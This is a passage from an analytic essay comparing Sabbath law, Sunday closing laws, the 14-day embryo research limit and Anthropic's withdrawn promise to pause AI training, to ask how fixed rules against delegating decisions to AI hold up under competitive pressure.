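In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) holds that only saving life can override the Sabbath prohibitions on labours that the Torah itself forbids. Illness that is not dangerous, human dignity, or the need to carry out a commandment can also override the outer layer of rabbinic restrictions, known as *shvut*. For example, a Jew may not normally ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work on the Sabbath, but may do so for a sick person if the work breaks only a rabbinic restriction. The law committee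 of the Conservative movement, a branch of Judaism between Orthodoxy and Reform, adopted Nevins's ruling by 18 votes to none.

The two layers help the rule last because most requests for an exception can be granted without relaxing the 39 categories. The override for saving life removes the cases in which the rule would be hardest to defend. The drawback is a large body of restrictions that often serve no purpose in a particular case.

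The council could build its line on housing appeals in the same way. The core rule would be that no AI system decides an appeal. A fence around that rule would require officers to write down their own view before they saw any machine's draft. The line would cover appeals about garages, even if nobody minded who decided those. If a woman fleeing a violent partner needed somewhere safe that night, the system could place her at once, and the panel would hear her case in the morning.

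### The Maccabean exception

In the 160s BCE the Seleucid king Antiochus IV, who ruled Judea, outlawed Jewish religious practice, including the Sabbath. Some Judeans fled to hiding places in the desert, and soldiers attacked them there on a Sabbath. According to the US Catholic bishops' (USCCB) edition of *1 Maccabees*, a Jewish history of the revolt, the refugees neither threw stones nor blocked the entrances. They said, "Let us all die in innocence", and about a thousand people died. Mattathias, the leader of the revolt, and his companions reasoned that the enemy would soon wipe them out if everyone did the same, so they decided to fight anyone who attacked them on the Sabbath.

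Competitive pressure on the Sabbath was harshest in war, because an enemy who knows the other side will not fight one day in seven can attack on that day. Mosaic's *The Maccabees and Fighting Wars on Shabbat* (2016) mentions similar incidents when Ptolemy took Jerusalem in the fourth century BCE and when the Roman general Pompey took the Temple Mount in 63 BCE. It also notes that the book of Jubilees and a few texts linked to the Dead Sea sects rejected warfare on the Sabbath.

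Mattathias's decision changed Sabbath practice, at least according to his supporters. *Sabbath Observance, Sabbath Innovation* points out that few surviving Judean legal writings support fighting on the Sabbath, and that 1 Maccabees presents it as an innovation by Mattathias's family, the Hasmoneans. Josephus, a Jewish historian of the first century CE, treated the decision as the basis of normal practice. 1 Maccabees is favourable to the Hasmoneans, and the massacre makes their ruling look unavoidable, so readers have reason to be somewhat cautious about the round number of deaths and the neat sequence of events.

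Jews went on keeping the Sabbath after this exception for self-defence, most likely because they could not trigger the exception themselves. It applied only when an enemy attacked, which everyone could see, so a farmer could not use it to bring in his harvest. It also came to be used less often, because enemies gained less by attacking on the Sabbath once the Judeans would fight back. Permission to trade on the Sabbath would have been used more and more, because each open shop gives its neighbours a reason to open too.

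Mattathias also argued that the people who kept the law had to fight on the Sabbath to survive. The Talmud later argued similarly that one Sabbath could be broken to save a person who would then keep many more. This reasoning does not justify breaking the Sabbath for convenience or profit. The rebels were fighting partly for the right to observe the Sabbath, and fighting on it did not weaken anyone's wish to keep the next one. In the Gandhi story, by contrast, each pill weakened Gandhi's objection to taking another.

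The exception did grow, but over several centuries it expanded only from one kind of fighting to another. Josephus reports that about a century after Mattathias, Pompey's soldiers besieging Jerusalem used the Sabbath to raise earthworks against the Temple, because the defenders would resist a direct attack but not an enemy's preparations. Later rabbis allowed an army to continue a siege on the Sabbath if the siege had begun at least three days earlier.

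### Driving to synagogue

In the twentieth century American Jews moved to suburbs where many lived too far from a synagogue to walk. In 1950 three Conservative rabbis, Morris Adler, Jacob Agus and Theodore Friedman, wrote a ruling that allowed these families to drive there on the Sabbath. They wrote that if a family lived beyond reasonable walking distance, driving to synagogue did not violate the Sabbath and expressed loyalty to the faith. A later paper from the Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis, quotes this passage.

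Greene's *To Drive or Not to Drive* (2020) quotes the main argument that, in modern conditions, public worship outweighed not riding in a car because services were many people's only contact with religious life. According to The Forward's *A Driving Force in Jewish Life*, the law committee feared a "Sabbath-less Judaism" if it did nothing and hoped to revive observance. Joselit's *In the Driver's Seat* quotes Agus as saying that the aim was to save Jews, not *halakhah* (Jewish law).

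Orthodox authorities refused to make the same concession. A petrol engine burns fuel the whole time it runs, so in their view driving breaks the ban on kindling fire, one of the 39 categories. Only danger to life can override the ban, so attending a service does not justify driving. Anyone who cannot walk to synagogue has to pray at home or move closer. The rule is hard on elderly people and on families who cannot afford to live nearby, but it also leads observant families to live within walking distance of one another.

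The 1950 ruling differed from the Maccabean exception in two ways that affect how well a rule lasts. First, it allowed public worship to outweigh the ban on kindling, which is part of the rule's core, where earlier law had made exceptions only to save life. People could then reasonably ask whether visiting a lonely parent also outweighs the ban. Second, the ruling's condition was hard to verify. Anyone could see whether an army was attacking, but a neighbour who sees a car leave on Saturday morning cannot tell whether it is going to the synagogue or the shops.

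The permission matches what most Conservative congregants in the United States now do, as Jewish Louisville's *Conservative rabbis endorse use of electric cars on Shabbat* reports, but the movement's rabbis and institutions have largely not accepted it. The Jewish Theological Seminary, which trains Conservative rabbis, bars its rabbinical students from travelling by car on the Sabbath. JTA's *Israel's Conservative Movement Bans Driving to Shul on Shabbat* reports that the movement's Israeli rabbis prohibited driving to synagogue (*shul*) altogether. In The Forward's *Conservative Head Calls Sabbath-Driving Rule a 'Mistake'*, Ismar Schorsch, then the seminary's chancellor, calls the 1950 ruling a mistake and argues that the movement gave up on the ideal of living close to the synagogue and forming a Sabbath community. Several other leaders rejected his argument because they thought it ignored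 changes that no ruling could have prevented.

Electric cars reopened the dispute nearly 75 years after the ruling, since an electric motor burns no fuel. The Rabbinical Assembly published two opposing positions. Rabbis Fine and Leff permit electric cars for activities within the spirit of the Sabbath. Rabbis Schwartz and Weiner forbid habitual driving, even to synagogue, and reject the 1950 conclusion. The more lenient position extends the permission beyond its original purpose of attending services, which fits a slippery-slope argument. But the technology had also changed, and some of the movement's rabbis were trying to restore a stricter line.

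Critics have also blamed the ruling for the decline of the Conservative movement. Jewschool's *What the Conservative Driving Teshuva Represented* (a *teshuva* is a rabbinic ruling) argues that this claim rests more on wishful thinking than on historical analysis. Jewschool's objection is a good one, because people choose congregations whose rules suit them.

Suppose a suburb has 1,000 Jewish families, 200 of them strict about the Sabbath. Whichever synagogue a family joins, 80% of children from strict families grow up to keep the Sabbath, compared with 20% of children from the other families. If all the strict families join a synagogue that forbids driving on the Sabbath and the rest join one that allows it, then a generation later 80% of the first synagogue's children keep the Sabbath and 20% of the second's. Neither rule has affected anyone in this example, but the difference makes the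 prohibition look very successful.

Real families sorted themselves in much the same way. Those who already drove on the Sabbath had reason to prefer a movement that accepted them, and people who stopped keeping the Sabbath could leave Orthodoxy, so their lapse no longer showed in Orthodox congregations. The 1950 ruling was also partly a result of lax observance, since it approved what many suburban Jews had already chosen. Researchers could test Schorsch's narrower claim more easily, by comparing how far members lived from their synagogues before and after 1950 in similar suburbs where rabbis had ruled differently. The permission plausibly removed one reason to live nearby. Showing that a stricter ruling would have kept those families observant is much harder, because many of them might have ignored it.

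### Rest for people but not for tools

The Sabbath stops people from working but doesn't always stop work from being done for them, which limits its usefulness as a model for a line against AI delegation. Two schools of early rabbis, named after the sages Hillel and Shammai, disagreed about this. The school of Shammai forbade people to leave dyes soaking or traps set on Friday unless the process would finish before the Sabbath began, and the Talmud links this view to a duty to let one's tools rest. The school of Hillel allowed the process to continue into the Sabbath, and Jewish law follows Hillel.

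Sabbath law restricts delegating work to other living beings. The commandment extends rest to servants and animals, and the rabbis added a restriction on asking non-Jews to work. An AI agent, software that can carry out long tasks without supervision, is hard to classify because it is a tool that does the work of a servant.

In his 2019 ruling, Nevins approaches this problem by asking who is responsible for what a machine does. In Talmudic law, someone who sends an agent to commit an offence is generally not liable for it, because the agent could have refused. But a courtyard cannot refuse, so if it "acquires" stolen goods that land in it, the owner is liable. Nevins argues that current machines resemble the courtyard, since they cannot refuse a task within their limits or pay a fine. But a self-driving car chooses its own route, so its passenger controls the work less directly than a ploughman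 controls a yoked ox. For these two reasons, Nevins places spoken requests to an intelligent machine on the Sabbath in the rabbinic layer. Under his ruling, people should not make such requests except for reasons such as illness, dignity or a commandment. They may arrange the same services before the Sabbath if doing so does not undermine the general experience of the day.

Barmash (2019), in *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins*, prefers to start from Deuteronomy's version of the Sabbath commandment, which tells Israelites to rest so that their servants may rest too. Barmash suggests working out rules for AI from the long history of relying on non-Jews' help. That history suits AI agents better than the law of tools does, because it concerns the difference between resting and having somebody else do the work.

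#### Timers and lifts

Manufacturers and engineers have designed appliances and lifts that rely on Hillel's permission. 99% Invisible's *Sabbath Mode* reports that General Electric introduced a Sabbath setting in 2000 and now offers it on more than 150 ovens and other cooking appliances. The setting on one of its refrigerators disables the lights, displays and ice dispenser, so opening the door triggers nothing. Sabbath lifts run without anyone pressing a button. Some stop at every floor, while others go straight to the top and stop on the way down. Critics object that a passenger's weight still changes how much electricity the lift uses, so riding in one may count as operating it.

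*Can I Let My AI Agent Run on Shabbat*, from the Hasidic site Chabad.org, recounts early objections to timers. A mill loaded on Friday is already working when the Sabbath begins, but a timer can start something new partway through. People might also adjust the timer, or suspect a neighbour of switching on the lights by hand. Rabbis came to accept timers partly because timers became common and people no longer suspected their neighbours.

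Part of the protective layer around the 39 categories depends on what neighbours will think, which changes as a technology spreads. This is a weakness in the rule as a fixed line, though the categories themselves do not depend on what most people do. A restriction on delegating decisions to AI would weaken in the same way if it relied on delegation looking strange.

#### AI agents in 2026

In 2026, X users widely shared the question of whether a Jew could let an AI agent run over the Sabbath if the last prompt was sent on Friday afternoon. In Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?*, Dani Pattiz, a Reform rabbinical student, thinks this is allowed because religious Jews may already set up appliances before the Sabbath. Nevins acknowledges the argument that machines do not have to rest. Axios adds that Jews sometimes avoid a permitted act because it looks like a forbidden one or goes against the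 spirit of the law, and that this might deter an observant person.

The Chabad article is more cautious and bases its view on older cases. In the Talmud, one sage forbids leaving a water mill to grind on the Sabbath because the noise dishonours the day and passers-by may think the owner is working it. Another, Rav Yosef, permits it. Vending machines raised a different problem because they sell things on the Sabbath for an owner who may not trade. The accepted custom allows them because the owner set the machine up beforehand and the customer starts each sale. Many rabbis extend this to online shops, although some object that a shopkeeper who must still ship the goods is still involved in the sale.

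The article is stricter about AI agents than these cases might suggest. It says that permitting an agent to do a task on the Sabbath would be difficult while agents are still uncommon for that task. Even if agents become common and run silently, one that visibly conducts its owner's business may still detract from the holiness of the day. The article advises readers to ask a rabbi about their particular case, which makes the restriction more like a standard applied case by case.

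Other discussions in Israel have not settled the matter either. JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices?* describes a symposium at Herzog College in May 2026 where speakers asked whether a smart home that acts on its own avoids breaking the Sabbath, or whether its owner must let it rest like an ox or a donkey. The audience also debated whether Sabbath law might become subjective if it depended on how people perceive the day's character. Nevins would let a frail or ill person ride in a self-driving car within the local limits of Sabbath travel, but an article on Sefaria, a site for Jewish texts, reports that several Israeli rabbis consider a self-driving Sabbath car forbidden.

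Two Jewish rulings on AI come closer than Sabbath law to the fixed line this comparison needs. According to the Jewish newspaper J., the court of the Skverer Hasidim in New York banned its followers in 2023 from using AI in any way, as part of its existing restrictions on the internet. The ban applies every day, however well the technology works. Nevins's ruling reserves life-and-death decisions for people, except when waiting for a person would itself endanger life. Nevins considers the argument that using machines with greater moral consistency than humans would be permissible and perhaps mandatory, but still insists on human authority because a machine cannot feel guilt or be held morally accountable. Both rules restrict delegation directly, but they are recent and have not been tested as the Sabbath has.

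### Does a shared rule make abstaining easier?

Orthodox Jews go without phones and computers for 25 hours every week, which many other people would find unpleasant. *Electronic Media Abstinence in Sabbath Observant Jews* (2020), a small Israeli study, tested whether the Sabbath itself makes this easier. Ten observant Jews gave up all electronic media for 25 hours on a Sabbath and again on a weekday. After each period, they rated how much discomfort they had felt at 10:00 and how much they felt at the end, scoring 12 items from 1 to 5 each time.

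They reported less discomfort on the Sabbath. At both times they were significantly less anxious and restless, thought less about using their devices, and found it easier overall to abstain. At 10:00 they were also less at a loss for how to spend their time, and by the end they were less irritable and had fewer cravings.

The study compared each person with themselves, so differences in temperament between people cannot explain the result. But it had only ten participants, who rated their own feelings and answered the questions about 10:00 from memory. They also knew which day it was and may have expected the Sabbath to be easier. The study made 24 comparisons, covering 12 items at two times. About one would probably look significant by chance, but about a dozen did, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

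The reason the Sabbath was easier is less clear. Colleagues expect replies on a weekday, while on the Sabbath family and friends have put their phones away too, there are meals and services to attend, and nobody has to decide whether to abstain. Habit and religious belief may matter just as much. If the shared routine explains part of the difference, a fixed line may be easier for each person to keep when everyone around them keeps it too. The study measured only discomfort, not whether a weekly break makes people less willing to delegate decisions during the rest of the week.

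### Proposals for an AI Sabbath

Several Jewish and Christian writers have recently proposed the Sabbath as an answer to AI, though to address different problems. Moshe Koppel, an Israeli computer scientist whose laboratory builds AI tools for studying Hebrew texts, worries mainly about AI's effects on its users. In *The Case for Friction* (2026), he claims that AI lowers the value of human skill, weakens judgment and offers counterfeit friendship. After he had spent decades developing ways to identify authors from their style, a language model recognised his writing from a single unpublished page. He also finds himself relying less on his own reasoning in moral dilemmas.

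Koppel thinks the Sabbath helps because it is difficult. He says it brings people together in person, separates their status from what they produce, and makes time for studying religious texts for its own sake, which no machine can make redundant. He does not want to stop AI, and thinks people should not want to. He relies mostly on his own experience and on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that traditions can contain practical wisdom their followers cannot explain. That idea is a reason to hesitate before dropping an old practice, but it does not show that the Sabbath protects anyone's judgment from AI.

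Nevins similarly says in The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars* that a day without screens gives people room for human relationships. Schultz observes in *Shabbat in the Age of AI* that the prohibitions people notice most change with technology. When most Jews farmed, the ban on harvesting mattered most, and now the ban on electronics does. Schultz expects the Sabbath in an age of AI to become a celebration of being human and of having been created.

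Two Christian writers are more concerned with work. A. Trevor Sutton, a scholar of technology, argues in Christianity Today's *Agentic AI Isn't Laborsaving If You Don't Know How to Sabbath* (2026) that agents that never stop will make their owners more restless. He argues that earlier labour-saving devices did not bring leisure, because people raised their expectations. Washing machines led to higher standards of housework, and the average American married couple spends almost as many hours in paid work as in the 1880s. The biblical commandment also gave rest to servants and animals, so Sutton wants people to let their robots rest, for their owners' sake.

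The Episcopal priest Michael DeLashmutt argues in *Faith's answer to AI*, published by Religion News Service, that AI could free people from drudgery but that under present-day capitalism it leads to job losses and concentrates wealth in a few hands. He offers the Sabbath as a vision of a different economy, in which rest is the purpose of creation rather than a reward for productivity. He does not propose a rule about which tasks people should keep. His diagnosis overlaps with the gradual disempowerment argument, but a day of rest alone would not change who owns the AI systems.

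Of these writers, only Sutton asks for the machines themselves to stop. The council could try this by switching off its appeals system one day a week. If the year's 600 appeals arrived evenly across the week, about 86 would come in on the day off. If officers heard those 86, the council would have to keep a working panel, and its officers would stay in practice. But on a true Sabbath the officers would rest too, and the 86 appeals would each wait until the system was switched back on the next morning.

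## How competition wears down a fixed line

A shopkeeper who closes on Saturday loses a day's sales, and loses more if the shop next door stays open and takes the customers. Some religious communities accept such losses for generations. Most councils, hospitals and companies that promise not to delegate a decision have no comparable reason to keep their word, and they will probably weigh what they would gain by crossing the line against what they would lose. The gain from delegating tends to grow as AI improves, so a line that is easy to keep this year may become hard to keep within five years.

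### When it pays to cross

A simple model with invented numbers makes this comparison explicit. An actor keeps a fixed line while

*G* + *D* < *pF* + *L*

*G* is the gain from crossing the line, and *D* is the loss from holding back once rivals have crossed it. *p* is the chance that the authorities catch an offender, and *F* is the penalty. *L* is the value the actor places on the rule itself, whether out of faith, principle or concern for its reputation. *G*, *D*, *F* and *L* must be in the same units, such as thousands of pounds a year. That is a strong assumption for *L*, since few observant Jews could state the value of the Sabbath in money.

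Suppose no rival has crossed the line, so *D* is 0, and *pF* + *L* is 10. The gain starts at 1 and doubles every year. After three years it is 8, and the actor still keeps the line. During the fourth year it passes 10 and the actor crosses, although neither the penalty nor the actor's principles have changed. Three years of perfect compliance would have given an observer almost no evidence about whether the actor would comply in the fourth.

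Stiffer penalties delay the line's failure only briefly if the gain from delegating doubles every year. Raising *pF* + *L* from 10 to 20 would make the line last one more year, as would a tax that took half the gain. But if the gain levelled off at 6, the original line would hold indefinitely, so the model predicts failure only where the gain keeps growing.

Lawmakers can do better by tying the penalty to the gain. If the penalty is *k* times the gain and *D* is still 0, the actor keeps the line while (1 − *pk*)*G* < *L*. When *pk* is at least 1, the left side is zero or negative, so anyone who values the rule at all will keep it however large the gain becomes. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine must be at least ten times the gain for *pk* to reach 1. With *pk* at 0.8 and *L* at 2, the actor abandons the line once the gain passes 10.

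A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the penalty is capped at bankruptcy, while the gain may keep growing. The penalty needed to hold the line also rises once rivals have crossed. If an actor loses half as much by holding back as it would gain by crossing, *pk* has to be at least 1.5 to guarantee that the line holds.

In a hypothetical town that bans Sunday opening, four shops share a street. Each could make an extra £800 by opening on a Sunday, and each loses £200 to every rival that opens while it stays shut. The owners differ in how much they care about the expected fine and their own principles.

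| Shop | Reasons to stay shut (*pF* + *L*) | Rivals already open | Reasons to open (*G* + *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | £700 | 0 | £800 |
| Grocer | £950 | 1 | £1,000 |
| Draper | £1,100 | 2 | £1,200 |
| Bookseller | £1,300 | 3 | £1,400 |

The baker opens, which gives the grocer enough reason to open, and so on down the street. Even the bookseller, whose reasons to stay shut are nearly twice as strong as the baker's, eventually opens. If the town raised the expected fine by £150, the baker would stay shut and so would everyone else, so a small change to the least committed shop's incentives decides what all four do. On a real street, the process might stop partway, because each new opening also leaves fewer extra customers for the next shop.

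The council that decides housing appeals faces less of this pressure, because applicants cannot take their appeals to the next town. By delegating, it would mostly save on officers' salaries. The pressure would increase if the government compared councils' costs and cut the grants of the expensive ones.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, for much the same reasons. The more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it, and they expect companies to face strong pressure to delegate regardless of the letter or spirit of the law. They also warn that countries that forgo the benefits of AI could fall behind. The most powerful economies would then be those whose people had lost the most influence. Even so, they think such limits may be useful steps towards something more robust.

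They give several reasons to expect the gain to keep growing. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must also pay social security contributions and at least the minimum wage for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Governments chose those rules and could change them, so they control part of the gain from crossing the line.

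The conclusion that limits are stopgaps depends on the gain from breaking them exceeding the penalty. It is weaker where legislators can tie penalties to profits and inspectors can detect violations. But delegation is often hard to detect. A firm that quietly follows its AI system's advice while a manager signs the decisions is much less likely to be caught than a shop that opens when the law requires it to close.

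### Work on Saturday, trade on Sunday

About two million Jews moved from eastern Europe to the United States between the early 1880s and the mid-1920s. Many found work in clothing factories that, like most American workplaces, ran from Monday to Saturday. Anyone who stayed home on Saturday lost a sixth of the week's pay and risked losing the job. Many therefore worked on the Sabbath, some after going to an early service. Jewish employers often opened on Saturdays too, because their competitors did. Orthodox rabbis continued to forbid Saturday work, but much of the community broke the rule.

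The five-day week later removed much of this pressure. Historians often credit a New England spinning mill with adopting the first one in the United States, in 1908, to accommodate its Jewish workers. From 1940 federal law required many employers to pay extra for work beyond 40 hours a week, and Saturdays off became normal, so keeping the Sabbath no longer put a factory worker at a disadvantage. This probably came too late for many families, whose children had grown up without the practice at home.

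#### *Braunfeld v. Brown*

Sunday closing laws protected Christian shopkeepers from this kind of competition. A grocer who wanted to close on Sunday lost no sales to rivals that day, because the law made them close too. The same law put shopkeepers with a different day of rest at a greater disadvantage, because they had to close on Sunday as well as on their own day.

Abraham Braunfeld and several other Orthodox Jewish merchants sold clothing and home furnishings in Philadelphia. They closed from Friday evening until Saturday evening and relied on Sunday trade to make up for it. In 1959 Pennsylvania banned Sunday sales of the goods they sold, which left them with a five-day trading week while their competitors had six. Braunfeld argued that he would have to give up either his business or his Sabbath.

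In *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled against the merchants by six votes to three. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that Pennsylvania had not outlawed any religious practice and had only made one more expensive. He accepted that a state could exempt people who rested on another day, but said it might refuse because exempt shops could gain an advantage by trading on Sunday while their rivals were shut. Other shopkeepers might also claim a religious belief to get the same advantage. In dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that 21 of the 34 states with general Sunday laws already had such an exemption, and he saw no sign that these exemptions caused the states serious trouble.

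The same difficulty would arise under a common line on AI. If the law kept housing appeals in human hands everywhere, no council would be at a disadvantage for complying, but a town that also wanted people to decide school places still would be. And if the law exempted emergencies, councils under pressure would have a reason to describe more cases as emergencies. Brennan's evidence suggests that this problem can be manageable, at least when an exemption requires giving up something valuable in return, as closing on Saturday did.

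#### How the closing laws went

*The Church vs. the Mall* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2006) traces American Sunday closing laws, or "blue laws", back to 1610. All thirteen colonies had them, and by the end of the nineteenth century nearly every state banned at least some activities on Sunday. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld such laws but left room to challenge a state whose list of banned activities bore no relation to its aims.

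Many lists were open to this challenge because legislators had added exceptions piece by piece. In Arkansas, shops could sell film and flashbulbs on Sundays but not cameras. Some New Jersey counties let shops sell disposable nappies but not washable ones. Courts struck down some of these laws and legislatures repealed others, until most states had none.

The evidence that commerce defeated religion is mixed. Texas changed its law partly because the industries it regulated lobbied for the change. In other states retailers disagreed, and small businesses were more likely to support the laws. Unions argued on both sides. Gruber and Hungerman cite a study that found no social or economic condition, such as strong unions or more women in paid work, that was consistently associated with having a closing law. Competition was one of several forces working against the laws, and the exceptions written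 into them did at least as much to make them indefensible in court.

It is also unclear whether shops gained from repeal. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that their profits could fall, which makes sense if customers spend the same amount over seven days as over six and shops have to pay staff for the extra day. A later study found evidence against his argument. If he was right about some towns, shopkeepers there had good reason to support a law that kept every shop shut, even though each would have opened if the others had stayed shut.

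Businesses may break a fixed rule when the gain exceeds the penalty. During the 1980s, British do-it-yourself chains such as B&Q opened on Sundays in breach of the Shops Act 1950, because the fines were small compared with a day's takings. Councils sought court injunctions, which carried the heavier threat of punishment for contempt. In 1994 Parliament allowed large shops in England and Wales to open for six hours on Sundays.

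#### What repeal changed

Gruber and Hungerman used the American repeals to measure how much the laws had supported another habit, churchgoing. They compared survey answers given between 1973 and 1998 by Catholics and Protestants in ten states that repealed their laws and six whose laws did not change. The survey scored attendance from 0 (never) to 8 (several times a week), and the average was a little over 4, or about once a month.

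After repeal, church attendance fell by 0.21 points relative to the other states, or about 5% of the average. The share of people who went every week fell by 15%. The share who never went did not change, which suggests that regular churchgoers went less often and few stopped altogether. Donations and church spending also fell. According to the magazine Liberty, religious giving dropped by 13%, or about $109 per person a year. Drinking and drug use rose, but only among people who had been religious before repeal. The gap in heavy drinking between religious and non-religious people shrank by about half.

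Gruber and Hungerman tested whether people were already losing interest in church, which might have led legislators to repeal the laws. They found no drop in the two years before repeal. Nor did people leave sports clubs, political clubs or other groups after repeal, as they might have if social life in general had been declining. The evidence on attendance is therefore fairly strong. The survey evidence on donations is thinner, since it covers only three states that changed their laws.

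Sunday closing laws removed some of the alternatives to church without requiring anyone to attend, and a noticeable minority went less often after repeal. A ban on delegating decisions to AI might support habits in the same indirect way. For instance, officers who have to decide housing appeals have a reason to keep up with housing law. But most churchgoers kept going after repeal, so a habit with other support can outlast the rule that protected it.

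#### Sunday in the German constitution

Germany's constitution protects Sundays and public holidays as days of rest and "spiritual improvement", in a clause carried over from the Weimar constitution of 1919. In 2006, Berlin passed a law that let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas. The Protestant and Catholic churches challenged it, and in December 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this was unconstitutional. States may allow occasional exceptions, but the court held that neither shop owners' interest in sales nor customers' ordinary wish to shop is enough to justify one.

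The ruling protects the line better than the American laws did because it does not accept profit as a sufficient reason to open on Sundays. Even if retailers' potential profits from Sunday trading doubled, their legal case would be no stronger. They could still campaign to amend the constitution, but they would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament.

Retailers and customers have still used technology to get round Sunday closing. Customers can order online on a Sunday, and some shops no longer need staff. In December 2023 the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled that unstaffed mini-markets run by the chain Tegut had to close on Sundays like other shops. The state parliament changed the law the following year so that small automated shops could open. An exception for shops without workers seems harmless if the purpose of Sunday closing is to give shop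 workers a day off, but it also gives retailers a new reason to replace their staff with machines.

### A limit that cost nothing for decades

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made this law in 1990, and many other countries adopted the same limit in laws or guidelines. At about 14 days the primitive streak appears, a faint line of cells that marks where the body will form, and the embryo loses the ability to split into twins. The committee knew that development is gradual and that it could have defended a slightly different day, but it wanted a precise limit so that the public could be sure where research would stop.

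For the next quarter century, scientists gave up almost nothing by obeying the rule, because they could rarely keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. Then in May 2016, two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York, reported that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both teams ended their experiments because of the limit.

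The limit now prevented scientists from studying the third and fourth weeks of development, when organs begin to form. Researchers argued that studying this period could help explain miscarriages and birth defects. Calls to reconsider the rule appeared in the journal *Nature* the same month. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and funders follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It asked countries to hold a public discussion, and said that where the public and the law supported longer experiments, reviewers could consider them case by case. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024, though neither could change the law by itself.

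The timing fits the model well. Pressure on the rule was weak while breaking it offered almost no gain, and grew quickly once laboratories came within two days of the limit. The long record of compliance before 2016 is therefore poor evidence that the rule was strong.

Still, the rule held the first time it was tested, and both teams stopped. In Britain, researchers need a licence to work on embryos, and those who break the law can go to prison. Scientists everywhere also want to publish, so they have little reason to break the rule in secret. Those who want a longer limit have mostly argued for one openly, and the Dutch and British proposals would replace one fixed number with another. Someone worried about slippery slopes could reasonably ask whether the new limit would also be moved once laboratories reach day 27.

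Researchers have meanwhile found a way to study later stages without crossing the line, by growing structures from stem cells that closely resemble embryos. In 2023 several teams reported models of human development at around the second week. In many countries the law does not treat these models as embryos, so the 14-day limit does not apply to them. The models reduce the gain from breaking the rule, which helps the rule last, but they may also raise some of the concerns that led people to want the limit.

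A ban on delegating a decision that AI still handles badly is in the same position as the 14-day rule on embryo research before 2016. Legislators can pass it easily and nearly everyone will obey it, but nobody will know how well it holds up until AI is good enough that people are tempted to delegate the decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 that set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. This was not a fixed line on delegation, since Anthropic could continue once it had the safeguards. But competition was likely to test the promise, because Anthropic had imposed the limit on itself while its rivals remained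 free to go ahead.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each actor produce a bad result for all. The overall danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

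In the model's terms, Anthropic was describing *D*, the loss from holding back. Unusually, this loss is to safety as well as to the company. While caring more about a rule's purpose ordinarily gives an actor more reason to keep the rule, on Anthropic's reasoning a developer that cares a great deal about safety may have more reason to stay in the race, since it thinks the world would be worse off if less careful companies took the lead.

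Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness than in safety rules. Some safeguards the most capable models would need might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

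The old commitment was also less firm than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Nobody outside the company could impose a penalty under either version, so the promise rested on Anthropic's principles and on the embarrassment of breaking it.

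#### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its own highly capable model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. In both situations, it would lose little to careless rivals by waiting. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

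Conditional promises like these can keep a fixed line in place if enough actors make them. If all four shopkeepers on the street promised to stay shut as long as the others did, none would have to fear losing customers, and each could easily see whether the others had kept the promise. AI companies cannot check on one another's laboratories as easily. The arrangement also fails if one important competitor refuses to join, and Anthropic changed its policy because it expected some competitors to go ahead regardless.

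#### The critics' reply

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its commitments. Some of them have concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worthless. If Anthropic could not keep such a commitment, they ask, why should anyone else make one?

Williams and Freund raise the same concern about other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's. They also think the old promise was useful even if Anthropic might never have kept it. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a public commitment would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. A pause would have been credible evidence that the company took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. The company is unlikely to achieve the same effect by admitting to a high risk in a report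 while defending the release. They argue that if Anthropic believes this is a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company an incentive to conclude that its models had not reached a threshold, because admitting that they had could have forced it to pause. The new policy commits it to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a promise it would not honour.

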